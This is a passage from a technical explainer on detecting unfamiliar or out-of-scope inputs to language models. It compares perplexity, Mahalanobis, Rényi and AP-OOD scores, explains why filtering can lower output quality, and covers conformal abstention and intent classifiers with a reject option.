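| Energy | The overall size of the raw scores | Raw scores for the whole vocabulary |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the training embeddings | Embeddings and a sample of training text |
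| Relative Mahalanobis distance | That distance minus the distance from general text | The same, plus a broad background sample |
| Rényi divergence from uniform | How peaked the predictions are | The full distribution at each step |
| Projection onto a reference set | Distance from the nearest familiar profile | The full distribution and a reference set |

The two Rényi scores need more information from the model than the label "black-box" suggests. An online service that returns only the few most likely tokens at each step does not provide enough information to compute either score, and LM-Polygraph classes the first as a white-box method.

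All the scores are quick to compute. Darrin and colleagues measured 0.1 milliseconds for the maximum softmax probability, 2 for the divergence from uniform, 3 for the Mahalanobis distance and 90 for the projection. The Mahalanobis distance also needed 40 seconds of preparation.

### Perplexity against embeddings

The clearest early comparison is the 2022 study by Ren and colleagues. They tested whether each score could separate held-out BBC articles from five other kinds of text, using a version of PEGASUS trained to summarise BBC articles. The table gives the AUROCs.

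| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Forum discussions | Chat transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Input Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input relative Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
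| Output relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than chance, while the output relative distance reached 0.958. Embeddings detected chat transcripts and Reddit stories almost perfectly, unsurprisingly, since these bear little resemblance to news. News articles from other publishers were harder to detect, and the background Gaussian helped most with these, raising the input score on CNN from 0.651 to 0.828.

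The simple classifier had the highest AUROC on both news sets, but its scores for other publishers' news overlapped heavily with its scores for chat and forum text. With the relative distance, the news sets scored between the BBC articles and the chat. An operator who wants to summarise slightly unfamiliar news but refuse chat transcripts needs that ordering, which AUROC doesn't measure.

For the two distance measures, output scores beat input scores on the news sets. Ren and colleagues suggest that poor summaries, such as repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from the reference summaries. In translation, input scores did slightly better. The input relative distance scored between 0.798 and 0.969 on eight of the nine test sets, all except the legal text, which the translator handled well. Perplexity scored below 0.5 on six of the nine.

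### Why perplexity fails

Perplexity is computed from p(y | x), the probability of the output given the input. Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on p(x), which perplexity does not estimate. Unfamiliar inputs often, but not always, produce high perplexity, since the model may assign low probability to every word of its output.

The summariser habitually writes "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that is easy to continue once it has begun. If each token had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be about 1.1. A careful summary of a BBC article involves choices about what to mention and how to phrase it, so its tokens might have an average probability nearer 0.5 and a perplexity of about 2. A perplexity filter would then withhold the good summary and show the useless one. These probabilities are invented, but the ordering matches Ren and colleagues' finding that the model's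 perplexity was typically lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on the BBC articles it was trained for.

Reversing the score, so that the filter flags low perplexity, would improve it from 0.424 to 0.576 on CNN and Daily Mail but lower it from 0.909 to 0.091 on Reddit stories. The model was too confident on CNN and Daily Mail and uncertain on Reddit stories, so neither direction works for both. The same problem applies to RAINPROOF's first score, which depends on unfamiliar text making the model more confident.

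### How RAINPROOF performed

Darrin and colleagues tested their scores on the specialised translators and the conversational model, a version of DialoGPT tuned on MultiWOZ. Each figure below is an AUROC averaged over several datasets.

| Score | Reference data | Language shifts | Domain shifts | Dialogue shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi divergence from uniform | No | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Energy | No | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
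| Maximum softmax probability | No | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | No | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Rényi projection | Yes | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

In all three columns, the divergence from uniform beat the other scores that need no reference data. Reference data helped with dialogue, where the projection raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.86, but the projection did worse than the simpler score on language shifts.

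The average of 0.95 for language shifts includes some easy cases. The German translator's detector separated German from Dutch and from French with an AUROC of 1.00, and the Spanish one did the same for Spanish and French. The AUROC was 0.91 for Spanish against Catalan and 0.87 for Dutch against Afrikaans. At the threshold that catches 95% of the Afrikaans, the detector also rejects 67% of the Dutch. The projection score's decisions are the easiest to explain, but its AUROC was only 0.70 on Catalan, the task that the explanations illustrate.

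The divergence score also varied across domain shifts. It reached 0.86 on German medical text, which the translator handled better than its usual material, and 0.76 on Spanish parliamentary text, which it handled badly.

The Mahalanobis distance did less well here than in the summarisation study, and Darrin and colleagues attribute this to its use of a single Gaussian. When they plotted a translator's embeddings in two dimensions, the points formed several clusters, and the mean of several clusters can fall in an empty region between them. Fitting one Gaussian per label avoids this problem in classifiers, but a translator has no labels. The comparison also left out the relative distance, which was the stronger of the two distance scores in Ren and colleagues' study.

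### Larger models

The results were much weaker on BLOOMZ, a multilingual model trained to follow instructions, with German as the unfamiliar language. The Rényi divergence from uniform reached an AUROC of 0.58, and the Rényi projection reached 0.71. The Fisher-Rao version of the divergence score got 0.50, which is no better than chance. Maximum softmax probability reached 0.59 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.66. Even the projection rejected about four in five acceptable inputs at the threshold that catches 95% of the German inputs.

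In a test with Russian and German on a larger translation model from Facebook, the divergence scored 0.72 and the projection 0.74. On NLLB, where the test consisted of declaring the wrong source language, the likelihood score instead did best, with 0.80, while the divergence from uniform scored 0.57. A model given text in a language other than the one declared may well assign low probability to every output, which the likelihood score would pick up.

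These experiments show that a score's ranking on one model is a poor guide to its ranking on another. They date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are small or old by today's standards, so they don't show how the same scores would perform on a current chatbot.

### AP-OOD and the trouble with averages

The embedding scores above reduce a text to the average of its token vectors. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which averaging removes the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Every text has two tokens, each with two coordinates. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The two groups are easy to separate on a plot of the tokens, but the average of every text is close to (0, 0), so no score that uses only the average can distinguish them.

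AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens deserve weight. It starts by rewriting the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions wⱼ, where h is the average embedding:

MD(h) = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀh − wⱼᵀμ)²

In the earlier example with covariance entries 4 and 0.25, the directions are (0.5, 0) and (0, 2). For the point (0, 2), they contribute 0 and 4² = 16, which add up to the same distance as before.

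Next, the method computes a separate weighted average of the tokens for each direction wⱼ. The weight of token s, with vector zₛ, is the softmax of β · wⱼᵀzₛ over the text's tokens, so tokens that point along wⱼ count for more. β controls how uneven the weights are. When β = 0, every token counts equally, and if there are also as many directions as embedding coordinates, the method becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. AP-OOD pools all the tokens of the training texts in the same way. Apart from a constant, the anomaly score is the sum, over all directions, of the squared difference between the text's pooled value and that of the training data.

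The toy example shows the effect with the single direction w = (1, 1) and β = 1. In a familiar text, the tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have dot products with w of 2 and −2. Softmax gives them weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so the pooled value is 0.982 × 2 − 0.018 × 2, or about 1.93. The training data as a whole have the same pooled value, so the text's distance is 0. In an unfamiliar text, both dot products are 0, so the pooled value is 0 and the squared distance is 1.93², or about 3.7.

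The method learns the directions from familiar text alone, by making the average distance of the training examples small. Shrinking every wⱼ to zero would also do this, so the training objective subtracts Σⱼ log ‖wⱼ‖² to penalise short vectors. The language model stays unchanged. If the operator has examples of unfamiliar text, a second version of the objective increases their distances.

### What AP-OOD improved

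Hofmann and colleagues repeated the BBC summarisation test with their own detector, which they trained on 100,000 examples and which has about as many parameters as the Mahalanobis method uses. They treat familiar text as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly classifies as familiar.

Using input embeddings, AP-OOD let through an average of 4.67% of the unfamiliar inputs across four datasets. The best older method, Deep SVDD, let through 27.84%. It trains a small network to map familiar examples close to a single point. On CNN and Daily Mail, AP-OOD let through 12.88% and Deep SVDD 74.20%. AP-OOD's AUROC there was 0.975, compared with 0.690 for the Mahalanobis distance. A detector with 16 times as many parameters, trained on the full BBC dataset, raised the average AUROC from 0.989 to 0.994.

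Hofmann and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.627 for the output Mahalanobis distance on CNN and Daily Mail, but Ren and colleagues had reported 0.944 for a score of the same name, slightly above AP-OOD's 0.935. One likely cause is that Ren and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to human-written summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues describe using the embeddings that the model generates. If so, much of AP-OOD's apparent lead on outputs comes from a weaker set-up of the older score.

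The main comparison also excludes the relative Mahalanobis distance, which needs background text. In a separate test on input embeddings, where the detectors received background text, AP-OOD had a higher AUROC than both the relative distance and the logistic classifier, regardless of the number of background examples.

Detecting unfamiliar sentences remains difficult in translation. AP-OOD let through 70.37% of them on average, compared with 77.08% for perplexity, the best older method by this measure. That makes AP-OOD a weak filter, although the test sets include legal text and ordinary news, which a translator may not need protection from.

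This experiment also allows a rare check on the earlier results, because both groups trained translators with the same basic architecture on the same English-French data and tested them on the same collections. The table compares their AUROC values.

| Score | Study | Law | Medical | Koran | IT | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input Mahalanobis | Ren and colleagues | 0.511 | 0.704 | 0.737 | 0.828 | 0.900 |
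| Input Mahalanobis | Hofmann and colleagues | 0.605 | 0.786 | 0.745 | 0.933 | 0.873 |
| Perplexity | Ren and colleagues | 0.392 | 0.363 | 0.657 | 0.343 | 0.359 |
| Perplexity | Hofmann and colleagues | 0.451 | 0.731 | 0.718 | 0.913 | 0.913 |

The embedding scores agree fairly well between the two studies, but perplexity goes from worse than chance in the first to above 0.9 in the second on IT text and subtitles. Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity suits translation better than summarisation because a source sentence leaves little freedom in how to translate it. A translation model is therefore confident on familiar sentences, and uncertainty suggests a problem, whereas a summariser is uncertain even on familiar articles because many summaries would be acceptable. This explanation fits their own results but not the earlier ones, which also came from translation. The models were trained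 for 2 million steps in the first study and 100,000 in the second, but neither study isolates the cause of the difference. An operator who wants to use perplexity as an OOD score needs to test it on the exact model in service, and again after retraining.

### Current chatbots

The summariser and the specialised translators have an encoder that reads the input and a separate decoder that writes the output. Most large chatbots are decoder-only, meaning a single network reads the prompt and continues it. BLOOMZ has this design, and its results suggest that success on small translators may not carry over to large chatbots.

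Hofmann and colleagues report that AP-OOD also works on Pythia-160M, a decoder-only model, which shows that the method doesn't depend on a separate encoder. But Pythia-160M has only about 160 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots. Hofmann and colleagues describe OOD detection for natural language as underexplored and leave large language models to future work. Other recent refinements they cite, such as Müller and Hein's 2025 proposal to normalise embeddings before computing the Mahalanobis distance, belong to a literature that mostly concerns images.

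For large models, they list the familiar obstacles of private, very broad training data and several stages of training. They also question how well success on particular datasets predicts whether a method will detect unfamiliar text in general, since most possible inputs remain untested.

If an operator uses its own past requests as the familiar sample instead, it needs more requests than the embedding has coordinates to compute the Mahalanobis distance. Otherwise the covariance matrix has no inverse, which the calculation requires. Ren and colleagues had 100,000 examples for their translator's 512-coordinate embeddings. A large chatbot's embeddings may have several thousand coordinates, so 3,000 saved requests could be too few. The operator would then have to compress the embeddings, simplify the covariance matrix, or use a score that doesn't need the matrix, such as the distance to the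 nearest saved request.

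## Unfamiliar input and poor output are different things

An out-of-distribution (OOD) filter can work as designed and still make a translation service worse. The usual argument for filtering is that unfamiliar inputs get worse outputs than familiar ones and the detector gives unfamiliar inputs higher scores, so withholding the outputs for high-scoring inputs will raise the average quality of what users see.

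The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true on average. Let Q be the average quality of all outputs, r the share that the filter withholds, and Q_w the average quality of the withheld outputs. The outputs that remain have an average quality of:

(Q − r · Q_w) / (1 − r)

This is higher than Q only if Q_w is lower than Q, that is, if the withheld outputs are worse than average. Suppose a service receives 50 familiar sentences, whose outputs have an average quality of 70, and 50 unfamiliar ones, of which 20 get outputs that score 80 and 30 get outputs that score 30. Outputs for unfamiliar sentences average 50, so the first premise is true. If the detector flags only the 20 unfamiliar sentences with good outputs, it raises no false alarms, but average quality falls from 60 to 55.

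### Four kinds of case

The table shows a translation for each combination of input familiarity and output quality. The Catalan rows are real outputs of the Spanish-to-English model that Darrin and colleagues tested, and the Spanish rows are invented.

| | Handled well | Handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (Spanish) | "El tren sale a las ocho" → "The train leaves at eight" | "Me está tomando el pelo" (he's pulling my leg) → "He is taking my hair" |
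| Unfamiliar (Catalan) | "A en Tom li agrada la tecnologia" → "Tom li likes technology" | "Això et posarà en perill" (that'll put you in danger) → "Això et posarà en perill" |

A perfect OOD detector would withhold both Catalan outputs. But a user would want the untranslated warning and the sentence about hair withheld, and could easily accept the stray "li" in the sentence about Tom.

How many requests belong in each cell depends on the kind of shift. Most Catalan sentences were both unfamiliar and badly translated, so filtering out unfamiliar input and filtering out poor output would largely remove the same sentences. The two filters would differ more on a 2014 news test set that Ren and colleagues gave to their English-to-French translator. Their best detector separated the news from held-out training text with an AUROC of 0.864, but the translator did slightly better on the news by BLEURT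 (0.731 against 0.674) and slightly worse by BLEU. Filtering out all of this news would therefore have done very little to protect users from poor translations.

A quality score can also be a weak detector of unfamiliar input. When Darrin and colleagues used COMET, which predicts translation quality, to detect changes of language, it reached an average AUROC of only 0.71.

### What filtering did to translation quality

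Darrin and colleagues tested the argument directly by setting each filter's threshold to withhold about 20% of familiar inputs and measuring the BLEU of the remaining translations. Without a filter, average BLEU was 53.7 on familiar text, 30.8 on OOD text and 48.1 overall. The table shows how each filter changed these scores, with separate columns for OOD text on a new subject (domain shift) and in a new language. The overall figure for maximum softmax probability is an average of the results for the two types of shift.

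| Filter | OOD text withheld | Change on remaining OOD text, domain shift | Change on remaining OOD text, language shift | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44% | +4.3 | +4.1 | +7.2 |
| Rényi divergence from uniform | 62% | +3.0 | +15.3 | +6.7 |
| Fisher-Rao distance from uniform | 46% | +3.5 | +4.3 | +6.7 |
| Energy | 32% | +2.3 | +0.1 | +3.9 |
| Rényi projection | 60% | −5.9 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
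| Mahalanobis distance | 61% | −0.1 | +2.3 | +2.2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 39% | −9.9 | +1.7 | −1.7 |

Every filter helped when the language changed, though the energy score helped very little. But under domain shift, filtering by maximum softmax probability lowered the quality of the remaining out-of-distribution text by 9.9 points, and filtering by RAINPROOF's own reference-based score, the Rényi projection, lowered it by 5.9.

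Medical text accounts for most of both losses. The translators handled it well, but the softmax filter withheld 86% of the Spanish medical text and 76% of the German. The translators did much worse on parliamentary text, yet the filter withheld only 12% of the Spanish and 8% of the German. The Spanish medical translations that the filter let through had a BLEU of 41.5, against 59.4 for all the Spanish medical translations. If we treat BLEU as a simple average, the withheld ones must have scored about 62.

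The direction of the score probably explains part of this result. Darrin and colleagues don't subtract the average top probability from 1, and their rule flags high values, so read literally, the filter removes the outputs the model is most confident about. The likelihood filter, which removes improbable outputs, withheld just 6% of the medical text in each language and 40% of the German parliamentary text. Because the two scores are closely related, these opposite results suggest that the filters removed opposite ends of the range. An operator who flagged low softmax probabilities instead would probably have avoided the 9.9-point loss.

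But that operator would also have lost the ability to detect medical text. In the detection test, the softmax score separated German medical text from familiar German with an AUROC of 0.85, which reversing the score would lower to 0.15. The translator was more confident on medical text than on its usual material, and it also translated medical text better. The operator would therefore need to flag text with high confidence to find unfamiliar input, but text with low confidence to find bad translations.

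The published figures seem to switch between these two aims. Likelihood has an AUROC of 0.82 on German medical text in the detection test, yet the likelihood filter withheld only 6% of that text and 19% of familiar text. A good detector would withhold more of the unfamiliar text. The Rényi divergence shows the same mismatch, with an AUROC of 0.86 but only 7% of the German medical text withheld. Its filter may therefore have removed uncertain outputs, even if the detection test flagged confident ones.

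### Likelihood and the change of sign

Likelihood caught far less OOD text than the Rényi divergence but was at least as good a filter. It produced the largest overall gain and withheld less text in total, 25.5% against 31.8%. The comparison slightly favours likelihood, because Darrin and colleagues gave the translation model extra training for that test to make it a strong baseline.

Darrin and colleagues nevertheless warn against filtering by likelihood. They argue that filtering helps on both familiar and unfamiliar text only if the score relates to quality in the same way on both. They measured quality with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in a translation with those in a reference translation. The correlation between likelihood and BERTScore was 0.25 on familiar text but −0.23 on unfamiliar text, where more probable translations tended to be worse. A filter that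 removes improbable translations would therefore tend to remove the better translations of unfamiliar text.

Copying may explain the reversal. A Catalan sentence repeated word for word can have a high likelihood, while a real attempt at translation involves choices between words, which lower the likelihood. Darrin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The reversal is also narrower than their warning suggests. Between familiar and OOD text, the correlation falls but stays positive when quality is measured with BLEU (0.28 to 0.06) or COMET (0.44 to 0.23). When only the domain shifts, the correlation with BERTScore barely changes, from 0.50 on familiar text to 0.48 on OOD text. The warning therefore applies mainly to unfamiliar languages. Likelihood was the best filter tested for new subjects in a known language.

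### When unfamiliar requests are rare

About a quarter of the text in these experiments was OOD. A real translation service may receive much less. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day, 5% of them OOD, and its filter withholds 62% of OOD requests and 20% of familiar ones, as the Rényi divergence did.

| | Requests | Withheld | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 500 | 310 | 190 |
| Familiar | 9,500 | 1,900 | 7,600 |
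| Total | 10,000 | 2,210 | 7,790 |

Only 310 of the 2,210 withheld requests, or 14%, are OOD. The general formula is:

share of withheld requests that are OOD = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

Here π is the share of all requests that are OOD, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In the experiments, where π was about 0.26, the same filter gives a share of about 52%. The detector is no worse in the 5% case, but there are 19 familiar requests for every OOD one, so false alarms far outnumber detections.

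The gain in quality also shrinks when OOD text is rarer. Suppose the filter removes OOD text but doesn't otherwise pick out bad translations, which is roughly how the Rényi projection behaved on average. Take the BLEU scores of 53.7 for familiar text and 30.8 for OOD text, and treat BLEU as a simple average. If a quarter of the text is OOD, removing 62% of the OOD text and 20% of the rest raises the overall score by about 2.7 points. If 5% is OOD, the gain is about 0.6 points, and the service turns away 22% of requests. At that rate, a filter is worth using only if it also finds bad translations among the familiar requests.

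A stricter threshold makes false alarms manageable but misses more OOD text. Darrin and colleagues repeated their test with thresholds that withheld only 1% of familiar text. The Rényi divergence then caught 34.5% of the text in new languages and 5.5% of the text on new subjects. If 5% of 10,000 requests were OOD, all in new languages, the filter would withhold about 268 requests, of which 64% would be OOD. If the OOD requests were all on new subjects, it would withhold about 123, of which only 22% would be OOD. Choosing between thresholds requires judging how much harm each kind of error does.

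### Predicting quality instead

An operator who wants to withhold bad outputs can try to predict quality directly. In selective prediction, a classifier gives a label only when it is likely enough to be right. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on machines that recognise printed characters. In their version for text, which they call selective generation, the system estimates how good its output will be, whether or not the input is familiar, and abstains if the estimate is too low.

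Perplexity is an obvious candidate for the estimate, since training rewards a model for assigning high probability to good reference texts. Ren and colleagues compared it with people's ratings of summaries using Kendall's rank correlation, τ. This takes every pair of summaries and checks whether the score and the human ratings agree on which is better:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

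Without ties, a τ of 0.300 means that the two rankings agree on 65% of pairs, and a τ of 0 means that they agree on half. Lower perplexity counts as better.

| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat transcripts | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Output relative Mahalanobis | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| The two combined | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

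Perplexity predicted quality best on BBC articles, the kind the model was trained on, and barely predicted it on chat transcripts. The relative Mahalanobis distance did the reverse. Ren and colleagues compare this to a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Perplexity reflects ambiguity in the task itself, as when an article has many acceptable summaries, while distance from the training data reflects a lack of relevant examples.

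Ren and colleagues combined perplexity and distance by converting each score to a percentile rank and adding the two ranks. The summary "All images are copyrighted" might rank at the 10th percentile for perplexity but the 95th for distance, for a total of 105. A typical BBC summary at the 50th percentile for perplexity and the 20th for distance would total 70, so the system would withhold the copyright line first. Over all four datasets, the combination raised τ from 0.300 to 0.415, or from agreement on 65% of pairs to about 71%. A linear regression that learned the weights from a tenth of the data reached 0.422.

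This improvement depends heavily on the test mixture, which was three-quarters out-of-distribution. People rated the BBC summaries much higher than the chat summaries, so a score can do well on the combined data just by distinguishing the datasets. On the BBC articles alone, the combination was no better than perplexity. Each dataset had only 100 rated summaries, so small differences within a column could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit for a service that receives almost only familiar articles.

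In translation, Ren and colleagues used BLEURT scores in place of human ratings. Combining perplexity with the input distance raised τ from 0.286 to 0.361 across all test sets, and from 0.309 to 0.321 on familiar text.

### Quality-abstention curves

Ren and colleagues plotted quality-abstention curves to show operators what users gain when the system abstains, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. At each abstention rate, they removed the outputs with the worst predicted quality and averaged the quality of the rest. A useful score makes the curve rise early, because the worst outputs are removed first.

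The combined score gave the highest average quality at almost every abstention rate in both summarisation and translation, but the margins were modest. For summaries rated by humans, the area under the curve was 0.478 for the combined score, 0.474 for the relative distance alone and 0.458 for perplexity.

For translation, perplexity was the better single score until the system withheld about 65% of its outputs, after which the OOD score was better. Few public translators could withhold that much. Perplexity is therefore the better choice for an operator who can withhold 10% of translations and use only one score, even though it was a very poor OOD detector in the same study.

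Ren and colleagues also tracked which texts the system withheld first under the combined score. In summarisation, these were the chat transcripts and Reddit stories. Nearly all the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles remained until the system was withholding more than 30% of its outputs. In translation, the system withheld the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles first, and the legal text, which the translator handled best, was among the last to be withheld.

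### Abstention with a guarantee

A quality-abstention curve describes results on past test data but doesn't guarantee anything about future requests. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a score into such a guarantee, using a calibration set of examples with known answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use it to decide whether to answer a question or reply "I don't know".

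The operator runs the model on n calibration questions, computes an uncertainty score for each answer, such as its perplexity, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The operator also chooses α, the share of questions on which the system may abstain. The threshold is the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The system gives its answer to a new question only if the answer's score is no higher than the threshold.

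With 999 calibration questions and α = 0.2, the threshold is the 800th lowest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible positions among them. The system answers if the score falls in the first 800 positions, which has a probability of exactly 80%. This participation guarantee holds however good or bad the scoring method is.

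Xu and colleagues then derive a lower bound on the probability that an answer is correct, given that the system shows it:

P(correct | shown) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) · c/n

Here c is the number of calibration questions the model answered correctly, and 1 − β is roughly the share of those correct answers that score at or below the threshold. Suppose the model answered 599 of the 999 questions correctly, and 540 of those answers score at or below the threshold. Then 1 − β = 540/600 = 0.9, and the bound is 0.9/0.801 × 599/999, or about 67%. Without abstention, the model is right about 60% of the time. A score that separated right from wrong answers more sharply would raise 1 − β and therefore the bound.

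An earlier method by Yadkori and colleagues limits the probability that the system both answers and is wrong. Xu and colleagues consider their conditional version more useful, because an operator can already see how often the system answers. If a system answers 10% of questions and half of its answers are wrong, the chance that it answers any given question wrongly is only 5%, but a user who receives an answer can't trust it.

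The correctness bound is a little less firm than the participation guarantee because it uses c/n, the share of correct answers in one calibration sample, as the model's true accuracy. With 999 questions, that share could easily be off by three percentage points. Both guarantees are also averages over all questions, so the system could do much better than 67% on geography and much worse on medicine.

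Xu and colleagues tested the method on simple factual questions, using the small model Gemma-3-4B-Instruct and perplexity as the score. The answer rate and the accuracy of the shown answers both stayed above their guaranteed levels across a wide range of thresholds. They then improved the score by adding measurements of how strongly the answer was influenced by the parts of the network thought to store facts. This requires access to the model's internal states. Across six datasets, 75% of the shown answers were correct on average, the highest of the methods they compared.

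### Why input shift breaks the guarantee

The guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new question would be equally probable in any order. Input shift violates this by making the new question systematically different from the others. If the new question comes from a different source, its score is no longer equally likely to take each of the 1,000 positions, and the model's accuracy on the calibration questions no longer describes its accuracy on questions from that source.

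The failure can be hard to notice. Suppose 30% of requests start to come from a new subject on which the model is as confident as before but only 20% of its answers are correct. The system still answers 80% of questions, so the participation rate looks normal. But the share of shown answers that are correct falls from about 67% to 53%, and the operator will discover this only by checking answers. The summariser that was more confident on CNN than on BBC articles shows that a model's confidence can stay high after a change in input that lowers its accuracy.

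Some researchers are working on abstention when the source of questions isn't fixed. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) compares methods on runs where the questions switch from one trivia dataset to another, or alternate between the two. "Bandit feedback" means the system learns only the result of the action it took. This is realistic for a chatbot, because users can't correct an answer they never saw. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) addresses certified abstention under distribution shift for language models that make decisions.

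An operator with a fixed threshold can recalibrate it on a fresh sample of requests, but someone has to establish the right answers for that sample. An OOD filter can help the operator decide when to recalibrate, because a rise in flagged requests suggests that the calibration set no longer resembles the traffic. Recalibration may be necessary even without such a rise, because the correct answers can change while the questions stay the same.

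## Requests outside a chatbot's job

Giving out pasta recipes is outside a bank chatbot's job, but if the bot is built on a general model, neither an OOD filter nor a quality check would stop it from giving a customer a good one, because the model was trained on many recipes. Conversely, a customer might ask for her balance in a rare dialect. Her request is within the bot's job, even though the model's training data contained very little text like it.

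### Who decides what is in scope

The operator decides which requests are in scope and can change that decision quickly. If a bank adds mortgages to its chatbot's duties, mortgage questions that were out of scope come into scope. Changing the chatbot's duties doesn't affect whether an input is in-distribution, because that depends on the model's training data.

In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) define an off-topic request relative to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. They concede that the idea means little if the prompt lets the bot chat about anything.

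Requests outside a chatbot's scope used to fall outside its training distribution more often. A bank that trained a small classifier only on its own customers' messages could expect a recipe request to look unlike the training data, so an out-of-distribution (OOD) score would catch some out-of-scope requests. Far fewer requests are unfamiliar to a general model, so an OOD score is less likely to catch the ones that are out of scope.

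### Intent classifiers with a reject option

Older task-oriented assistants used an intent classifier. An intent is something the assistant can do, such as showing a balance or blocking a card. The classifier gives each intent a probability, and the assistant acts on the most probable one. If the assistant cannot reject a message, it must act on one of these intents even when a customer asks for a recipe, and it might block the customer's card.

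Designers could have the chatbot reject a message when its most probable intent scores below a confidence threshold. They could also add a reject class, an extra category trained on examples of out-of-scope messages.

A probability threshold can reject valid requests when intents overlap. Qian and colleagues give an example in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2022) of a bot with one intent for retirement accounts and another for reaching an agent. A customer who needs to talk to an agent about her retirement account might get a probability of 0.48 for one and 0.47 for the other. With a threshold of 0.5, the bot would reject her message even though it fits both intents.

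Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a test of this problem, now called CLINC150, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. It has 22,500 in-scope messages, covering 150 intents in ten areas such as banking and travel, and 1,200 out-of-scope messages, of which 1,000 are for testing. Paid crowd workers wrote the messages the way people talk to assistants. Many of the out-of-scope messages are close to supported ones. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope, but "create a contact labeled mom" is not. Out-of-scope messages are hard to collect. When the researchers asked for them, only about 69% of the messages they received qualified.

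The table shows the results for BERT, the language model that classified in-scope messages best. Recall is the share of out-of-scope messages that the system rejected.

| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Reject class, 100 training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Reject class, 250 training examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Separate in-or-out filter before the classifier | 94.4% | 46.5% |

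The Rasa toolkit had the highest recall of any system, at 66.0%, and an in-scope accuracy of 90.9%. Larson and colleagues put more weight on recall than on wrong rejections because, they argue, a missed out-of-scope message gets a completely wrong response, while a wrongly rejected customer only has to try again.

### Out-of-scope detection on a commercial platform

Wrong rejections look worse to a business. According to Qian and colleagues, companies judge chatbots by their containment rate, the share of conversations that the bot does not hand to a person, and every unnecessary rejection can lower it. The group worked on an enterprise platform where more than 10,000 customers design chatbots. The typical designer is not a machine-learning expert and often supplies no out-of-scope examples. The detector also has to train within a minute, and the whole language-understanding system must process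 each message within 10 milliseconds.

The method starts with the intent classifier's confidence. It then embeds the message and reduces the confidence in line with the distance to the nearest stored training example, with an extra reduction if that example is out of scope. By default, the system rejects the message if the final confidence is below 0.2. This resembles an OOD score, but it can help with scope because the designer supplies the stored examples, which describe the bot's job.

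The researchers compared four methods on eight public datasets. Where a dataset had no out-of-scope messages, they created some by removing a few intents from the bot's duties. For example, in a set of programming questions, they treated all questions about Python as out of scope.

| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reject class | 90.4% | 64.8% |
| Threshold on classifier confidence | 85.9% | 65.2% |
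| Separate in-or-out filter | 86.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence reduced by distance | 86.4% | 79.3% |

The reject class caught 92.8% of out-of-scope messages on subjects close to the bot's job, but only 32.7% of those on unrelated subjects, which one would expect to be easier to catch. The close messages came from the same removed intents as the reject class's training examples, and the reject class generalised badly to anything else. The distance method caught 80.8% of the close messages and 71.4% of the unrelated ones.

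All methods did much worse on three datasets designed to resemble the uneven data that real companies supply. On these datasets, the distance method rejected 54.9% of out-of-scope messages and had an in-scope accuracy of 69.4%. With a threshold that accepted 95% of in-scope messages, it also accepted 71% of out-of-scope ones.

Before launch, the team ran the new detector on a random 10% of live traffic for months. For more than 85% of messages, the top confidence score changed by less than 10%. This was reassuring for customers who had written rules around the old scores, but the comparison didn't measure how many of the new detector's decisions were right.

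### How current assistants keep to their topic

An operator who builds on a large model usually describes the bot's job in the system prompt, including which subjects it should decline and what to say when it does. The same model then judges each request and responds to it.

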